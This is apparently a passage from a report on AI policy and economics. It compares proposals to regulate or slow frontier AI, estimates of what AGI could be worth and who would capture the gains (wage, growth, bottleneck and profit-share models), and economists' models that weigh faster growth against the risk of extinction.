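A law could bind every developer in a country and remove the fear that a domestic rival will continue. Amodei's November essay proposes five elements: risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and government power to block dangerous training or releases. The speed limit is the 60-to-90-day waiting period, which a qualified agency could extend.

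He also wants companies to remain liable for harm when they fail to take reasonable care. Liability makes accidents more expensive for shareholders, but shareholders still cannot lose more than the company is worth. Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but not enough on its own.

Regulators would find it hard to judge which models are too dangerous, and companies with trillions of dollars at stake would contest their decisions. Lifland expects such disputes under any procedure, because the science of assessing these risks is immature. He would still rather let a government decide than trust companies to weigh the public's interests against their own. He prefers to limit how much compute developers may use for AI research, which would be easier to measure than danger.

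A compute limit would also change the pressure that existing contracts put on companies. Anthropic would still owe its suppliers the same amount, but it would have to use more of the machines to serve customers. If enough customers wanted that capacity, the bills would put more pressure on the company to sell products and less on it to speed up research.

National laws leave a gap because they do not bind developers in China. Lifland believes making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead, and would therefore probably require an international agreement. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risk very small, and gives international coordination a smaller role in his November essay.

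The proposed delays differ greatly in cost. Anthropic can pay for a six-week delay from its savings, but it owes $451.6 billion for compute by the end of 2030. It could afford a slowdown lasting most of the period until then only if customers kept buying models that had stopped improving quickly, or if suppliers agreed to change the contracts.

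## What would AGI be worth, and who would collect the gains?

Slowing AI research postpones its benefits, so the cost of a slowdown depends partly on what AGI would be worth. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (Shenk, 2026) reports forecasts that AI will add anywhere from 0.1% to 30% to yearly growth over the next decade. By 2035, the gap between the lowest and highest forecasts is nearly a quadrillion dollars. Investors would share any gain with customers, workers and governments, so their profits could be small even if the total gain were enormous.

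### Valuing AGI by the work it could do

The simplest estimates multiply the number of AI workers by what each would produce. Wachter and Wachter, for example, value Amodei's "country of geniuses" at $52 trillion a year, which is the output of 300 million workers at about $175,000 each.

Other estimates start from wages. *The AGI Windfall Mirage* puts the American white-collar labor market at about $9 trillion a year and criticizes the belief that the first company to build AGI would collect nearly all of it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics data used earlier gave about $4.5 trillion for office workers' wages. The starting figure therefore depends on which jobs and costs an analyst counts.

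The $52 trillion figure depends on 300 million new workers each producing almost as much as an American worker does now. About 165 million people work in the United States and produce $31.5 trillion a year, or $190,000 each, with the help of capital such as buildings, vehicles and machines. In a standard growth formula, output depends on labor to the power of two-thirds and capital to the power of one-third. By that formula, if 300 million workers joined the American economy and had to share its existing capital, output would double, a gain of about $31 trillion. Wages would fall by 29%, because each worker would have less capital to work with. Output per worker would recover only after companies had built enough capital for everyone.

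Prices would fall too. Suppose a company pays a lawyer $1,000 to check a contract. AI then does the job for $10, and the company has it check ten contracts for $100 in total. Those ten checks are worth less to the company than the $10,000 they would have cost at the old price, because it never thought the other nine were worth $1,000 each. The company is much better off, but the AI developer's revenue is a tenth of what the lawyer earned.

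The hardware for 300 million AI workers may also be years away. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) starts from an estimate that the human brain performs about 10¹⁵ computations per second. If AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers. That capacity has doubled roughly every ten months, and if it kept doubling at that pace, it would reach 300 million in about four years. Other estimates of the brain's computing power are up to a thousand times higher, and the highest would add more than eight years.

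Epoch AI estimated that a company like OpenAI has the hardware for about 7 million digital workers, counting only tasks that AI can already do. Its 90% confidence interval runs from 400,000 to around 300 million.

### How AGI could speed up growth

Counting workers treats AGI as a single addition to the economy. Growth models also include the effect of machines building more machines. These models usually assume a stronger kind of AGI than this report's definition, one that can do all human work, including physical work.

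In Trammell and Korinek's simplest case, machines can replace people at everything, and output is Y = AK + BL, where K is the number of machines, L is the number of workers, and A and B are how much each machine and each worker produces. Today, extra machines add less and less unless there are more workers to use them. Once machines can replace the workers, output grows as fast as machines can make more machines, and wages' share of income falls toward zero.

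Scarce land and minerals would slow this growth but might not stop it. Trammell and Korinek assume that natural resources earn 5% of income. In their formula, technology that improves by 1% a year produces annual growth of about 1.5% when capital earns a third of income, but 20% when machines earn the other 95%.

AI that automated only research would have a less certain effect. Trammell and Korinek use an average estimate of how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and calculate that it would raise long-run growth from a third of the population growth rate to half, or from 0.33% to 0.5% a year if the population grows 1% a year. Growth could be much faster for a while as companies moved computers into research. It could also accelerate without limit if other industries resemble chips and software, where research has been far more productive than average.

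#### When wages rise and when they collapse

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide work into small tasks and rank them by how much computation a machine needs to do them. Automation starts with the easiest tasks and works upward. It has two opposite effects on wages:

1. People concentrate on the tasks machines cannot do. Those tasks hold back the rest of production, so each hour spent on them becomes more valuable.
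2. Displaced workers compete for a shrinking set of tasks, which lowers their pay unless companies build enough machines to keep labor scarce.

In Korinek and Suh's calibration, machines can already do 61% of tasks. If the amount of capital stayed the same, labor would stop being scarce once machines could do 82%, even with people still doing the other 18%. Wages would then fall to the return on a machine doing the same work, about 64% below their starting level.

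| Scenario | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Automation continues at its historical pace | Grows about 2% a year | Rise with output |
| Machines can do everything within 20 years | Eventually grows 18% a year | Rise slightly, then collapse |
| Machines can do everything within 5 years | Same growth, but sooner | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Rapid automation, then a long tail of hard tasks | Grows more slowly once labor is scarce again | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

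The 18% growth rate depends heavily on the assumption that a dollar of machines produces 50 cents of output a year. Korinek and Suh subtract 10 cents for wear and 4 cents for savers' impatience, then halve the rest because people prefer to spread their consumption over time. If the machines produced 30 cents, growth would be 8%.

#### Why income could go to the owners of compute

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) separates bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. Producing energy is probably bottleneck work, and writing literature is probably supplementary. He finds that AI would eventually do all the bottleneck work, perhaps alongside people, and that output would then grow as fast as compute. Restrepo has advised Anthropic on economics since May 2025.

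In his model people keep earning wages, but nobody pays a person more than the cost of the compute needed to do the same job. Suppose one AI worker needs $50,000 of chips and datacenter space, which last four years. If investors require a 10% annual return and running costs take 40% of revenue, the break-even formula gives a price of about $26,000 a year. A person doing the same job for $175,000 would have to accept far less or find other work.

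At that price, 300 million AI workers would bring in about $8 trillion a year instead of $52 trillion. Building them would cost $15 trillion. The owners would earn an ordinary return on that investment, and most of the gain would go to whoever bought the cheap work.

### Reasons to expect smaller or slower gains

These models describe an economy in which AGI already exists and can do everything. Daron Acemoglu starts from what AI can do profitably within a decade. In an article for Fortune (2024), he estimated that AI could meaningfully affect only about 4.6% of tasks in the American economy. *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Acemoglu still expects AI to affect about 5% of tasks and raise productivity by roughly 0.55% over ten years. GDP would rise by more, 1% to 1.5%, because companies would also invest more.

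The productivity gain is approximately the share of tasks affected multiplied by the average saving on each, so Acemoglu's figures imply a saving of about 11% per affected task. If AI instead affected 30% of tasks and halved their cost, the gain would be 15%. Both of Acemoglu's inputs rest on early evidence about easy, well-defined tasks, which he thinks overstates AI's usefulness in harder work. But AI has improved greatly since 2024, so 5% of tasks now looks low. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel changed some of his inputs and got a gain of 0.7 percentage points *a year*, more than ten times his annual figure.

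Acemoglu told Lichtenberg that really large productivity gains from automation would require "something close to AGI". He therefore agrees with the optimists about AGI's economic importance, but he doubts that it is near.

#### Tasks that hold back the rest

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, argue that even perfect AI would raise output only modestly if the economy still depended on tasks it could not do. A hospital with instant, free diagnoses still needs nurses and operating rooms. They calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of GDP:

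New output ÷ old output = [1 ÷ (1 − s)]^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

σ measures how easily the economy can use more of one kind of work to make up for a shortage of another. Software accounts for about 2% of GDP, and with σ at 0.5, unlimited free software would raise GDP by only about 2%. Jones and Tonetti roughly assume that mental work accounts for about a third of GDP. At that share, the gain from unlimited free mental work depends much more on σ.

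| σ | Gain from perfect automation of mental work | Gain at current American GDP, $ trillion a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (Jones and Tonetti's choice) | 18% | 6 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 16 |
| 0.75 | 238% | 75 |

The American economy would gain $52 trillion only if σ were about 0.7. Jones and Tonetti support their lower figure with historical evidence, but the calculation holds everything else constant. In reality, many former office workers would move into the remaining jobs, and companies would redesign their work to need less of whatever was scarce. Both changes would increase the gain, though they could take years.

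Jones and Tonetti also simulate the coming decades. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would have been at a constant growth rate. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. It then accelerates without limit before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

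The numbers are preliminary, and one important input came from asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over. If the true rate of automation was half the rate based on ChatGPT's answers, the estimate of how much faster machines improve than people falls from at least 3.6 percentage points a year to at least 0.1.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement about growth to these bottlenecks. Even economists who model them reach very different growth estimates. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), in a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, describe an extreme scenario in which AI does almost half of today's mental work by 2030 and GDP grows 15% a year. At that rate, the economy would gain in little more than a year as much as Jones and Tonetti's main calculation gives for perfectly automating *all* mental work. In the working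 paper's modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth.

#### Slow institutions

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly but people and organizations to change more slowly. AI might find a promising drug in days, but clinical trials would still take years. They ask whether computer simulations and better regulation could speed up testing.

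They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether AI agents could conduct open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. Such results can go out of date quickly, and they plan to repeat the tests with newer models. The argument about institutions would hold even if AI passed these tests, because a hospital would still have to decide whether to trust a treatment that AI discovered.

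Delay hurts investors more than it hurts society. A benefit of $100 ten years from now is worth $74 today at a 3% discount rate, which a government might use for public projects, but $32 to an investor who requires a 12% annual return.

### How much would investors keep?

The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in the American economy kept only about 2.2% of the value their innovations created between 1948 and 2001. Customers received most of the rest through lower prices. He estimated that innovators kept about 7% at first and that competition then reduced those profits by about 20% a year.

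If AGI created $52 trillion of value a year and its developers kept 2.2%, they would earn about $1.1 trillion a year, several times the profit of any technology company today. They could earn much less if the total gain were smaller. The table applies both of Nordhaus's percentages to the estimates above.

| Basis for the estimate | Total gain, $ trillion a year | 2.2% of the gain, $ billion | 7% of the gain, $ billion |
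|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect mental work, σ = 0.3 | 6 | 125 | 400 |
| Perfect mental work, σ = 0.5 | 16 | 350 | 1,100 |
| 300 million workers sharing existing equipment | 31 | 690 | 2,200 |
| 300 million workers at $175,000 each | 52 | 1,140 | 3,640 |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's latest valuations imply combined profits of about $390 billion a year in ten years, under the assumptions used earlier for Anthropic's listing. If developers kept 2.2% of the gains, AGI would produce that much profit only under the estimates in the table's bottom two rows. The other estimates cover only the United States, so sales abroad could make up some of the difference, but Google and other developers would also take part of the profits.

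Nordhaus counted only profits above a normal return on investment, so a datacenter owner could earn its required return by renting out chips even if AI developers kept almost nothing. His figure is also an average over half a century of very different innovations, and some companies have kept far more of the value they created.

### What could change the developers' share

**Competition and open models.** At Nordhaus's erosion rate of 20% a year, an innovator's profits halve in about three years. If free models caught up fast enough to halve an AI developer's extra profits every six months, each new model would earn about a sixth as much over its life as it would at Nordhaus's rate.

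AGI could erode these profits even faster by speeding up everyone's research. Trammell and Korinek describe growth models in which faster innovation shortens each company's monopoly until further research is no longer profitable. A developer would keep more of its profits if its AI improved too quickly for rivals to copy.

**Scarce compute.** When AGI first arrived, there would be far fewer chips than profitable uses for them. In the earlier example, $50,000 of equipment could do $175,000 of work a year, so even after running costs, its owner could recover the purchase price in about six months. Korinek and Suh find that compute may earn very high returns at first, but only ordinary returns once companies have built enough of it.

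New datacenters take a year or two to build, so if AGI arrived, the owners of existing ones could charge very high prices in the meantime. A developer that rents its computers would have to pay those prices unless it had already signed fixed-price contracts. The prospect of charging these prices is one of the best financial reasons to build datacenters before AGI exists, but owners benefit only if AGI arrives before their chips wear out.

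**Taxation.** The American federal tax on corporate profits is 21%, which would reduce $1.1 trillion of profit to about $900 billion. The rate might rise, because most federal revenue comes from income and payroll taxes, which people pay largely out of their wages. If wages fell while corporate profits rose sharply, governments would need other revenue, and AI companies would be an obvious source.

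A government could take shares in AGI developers, limit their prices or decide who may use their systems, especially if it thought AGI was important to national security. Prices close to running costs would spread the benefits widely but leave little to repay earlier investors. Investors who expected such limits would invest less now. Part of OpenAI already belongs to a charity, its nonprofit foundation, which received about 26% of the company in the October 2025 restructuring.

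### Costs that other people would bear

#### Lost wages and jobs

Workers could lose a great deal even if the economy gained. In Korinek and Suh's model, restoring workers' original incomes right after a wage collapse would take about a third of national output. With 18% annual growth, the same incomes would take less than a tenth of output after nine years. AGI could therefore produce more than enough to compensate everyone, but owners of capital would have to give up part of their gains.

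Acemoglu worries about political stability. He told Lichtenberg that if 30% or 40% of new graduates could not find jobs, the past suggested a risk of revolution, though he said revolutions were hard to predict. Graduate unemployment that high would be far worse than the Anthropic Institute's modest scenario, in which AI raises unemployment by a tenth of a percentage point by 2030.

Output figures can also count harm as a benefit. Acemoglu (2025), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, gives the example of new work designing algorithms that manipulate people online. GDP rises when companies pay for this work, even though the people being manipulated are worse off.

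#### Growth against the risk of extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Charles Jones, one of the economists who did the bottleneck calculations, presents a simple model of the largest risk. In his main example, AI raises growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of human extinction each year it is in use. Society can stop using it at any time and keep the income it has gained.

Jones assumes that people value a year of life at six times what they consume in a year. Using AI for another year then gains them 10% of a year's consumption, but carries a 1% chance of losing something worth six years' consumption, which is an expected loss of 6% of a year's consumption. The gain is larger, so they should start using AI. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten times their yearly consumption,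 because the expected loss then equals the gain.

How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people.

| γ | Years of using AI | Consumption at the end | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times the starting level | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2% |

With γ at 1, people accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. With γ at 2, which many economists consider reasonable, they stop after less than five years. The same 10% growth can therefore justify a large risk or a very small one, depending on γ. At a yearly risk above about 1.7%, they should never begin, whatever the value of γ.

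The example considers only people alive now, so counting future generations would make extinction a much greater loss. But Jones also finds that people should accept considerably more risk if AI could extend their lives, because extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra consumption does. The model's hardest assumption to satisfy is that society can stop, since competing companies and governments may not be able to.

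Investors' financial losses from an AI catastrophe would be far smaller than the cost to the public. American government agencies value preventing one death at roughly $10 million or more. At $10 million per death, a 1% chance of killing all 340 million Americans has an expected cost of $34 trillion. Anthropic is worth about $2.3 trillion, so a 1% chance of losing everything costs its shareholders about $23 billion as investors. They would die too, but any one of them would change the risk very little by selling.

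*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) adds that bottlenecks may delay the benefits of AI while bringing its dangers forward. Rapid growth requires machines to take over nearly all the essential tasks, but an attacker may need to disrupt only one. AI that was superhuman at programming and mediocre at everything else could still help someone hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

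### Could narrower AI deliver much of the benefit?

Narrower AI does some kinds of work very well but cannot do most mental work. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins. Developers can also limit an AI's independence, so that it advises people but does not act alone. This is a separate restriction, and a narrow system that acts alone may still be dangerous.

Jones and Tonetti's formula gives a rough estimate of how much smaller the gain would be if AI became perfect at only half of all mental work, a half that accounts for a sixth of GDP. With σ at 0.3, output would rise by 8%, compared with 18% if AI were perfect at all mental work. With σ at 0.75, it would rise by 73% instead of 238%. Automating half the work provides only about 30% to 45% of the full gain because the remaining tasks limit output. Developers could do better by choosing the tasks that limit output most.

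*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report by Sytsma for the research organization RAND, compares AI that only assists people with AI that can replace them. The economy with autonomous AI is projected to be three times larger by 2045 than the one with assistive AI. This advantage is greatest when AI makes up at least 90% of the research workforce, and much smaller with partial use. RAND cautions that the autonomous scenario assumes developers have solved the safety problems, which nobody has yet shown they can do.

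Sytsma estimates that giving up autonomous AI until 2045 would be worthwhile if it brought other benefits worth 1.2 to 2.8 times current yearly GDP, or $38 trillion to $88 trillion for the United States. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1.1% to 2.6% chance of extinction would be worth the same amount. On these figures, anyone who thinks autonomous AI adds more risk than that should prefer narrower AI, even before counting lost jobs or people in other countries.

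Acemoglu offers a commercial reason to prefer AI that helps people. He thinks AI complements workers best when it lets them do things they could not do before, and gives the example of a tool that reliably finds and explains the best research in a field. Such a tool could earn money without replacing its user, and would not need to be AGI.

But it may be difficult to keep AI narrow. Trammell and Korinek point out that rising wages make replacing people more profitable, so companies would have a growing reason to automate the remaining work. Investors who chose narrow AI would give up some profit, while most of the benefit of lower risk would go to other people. Few would make that choice unless a law required their competitors to do the same, or customers paid more for the safer product.
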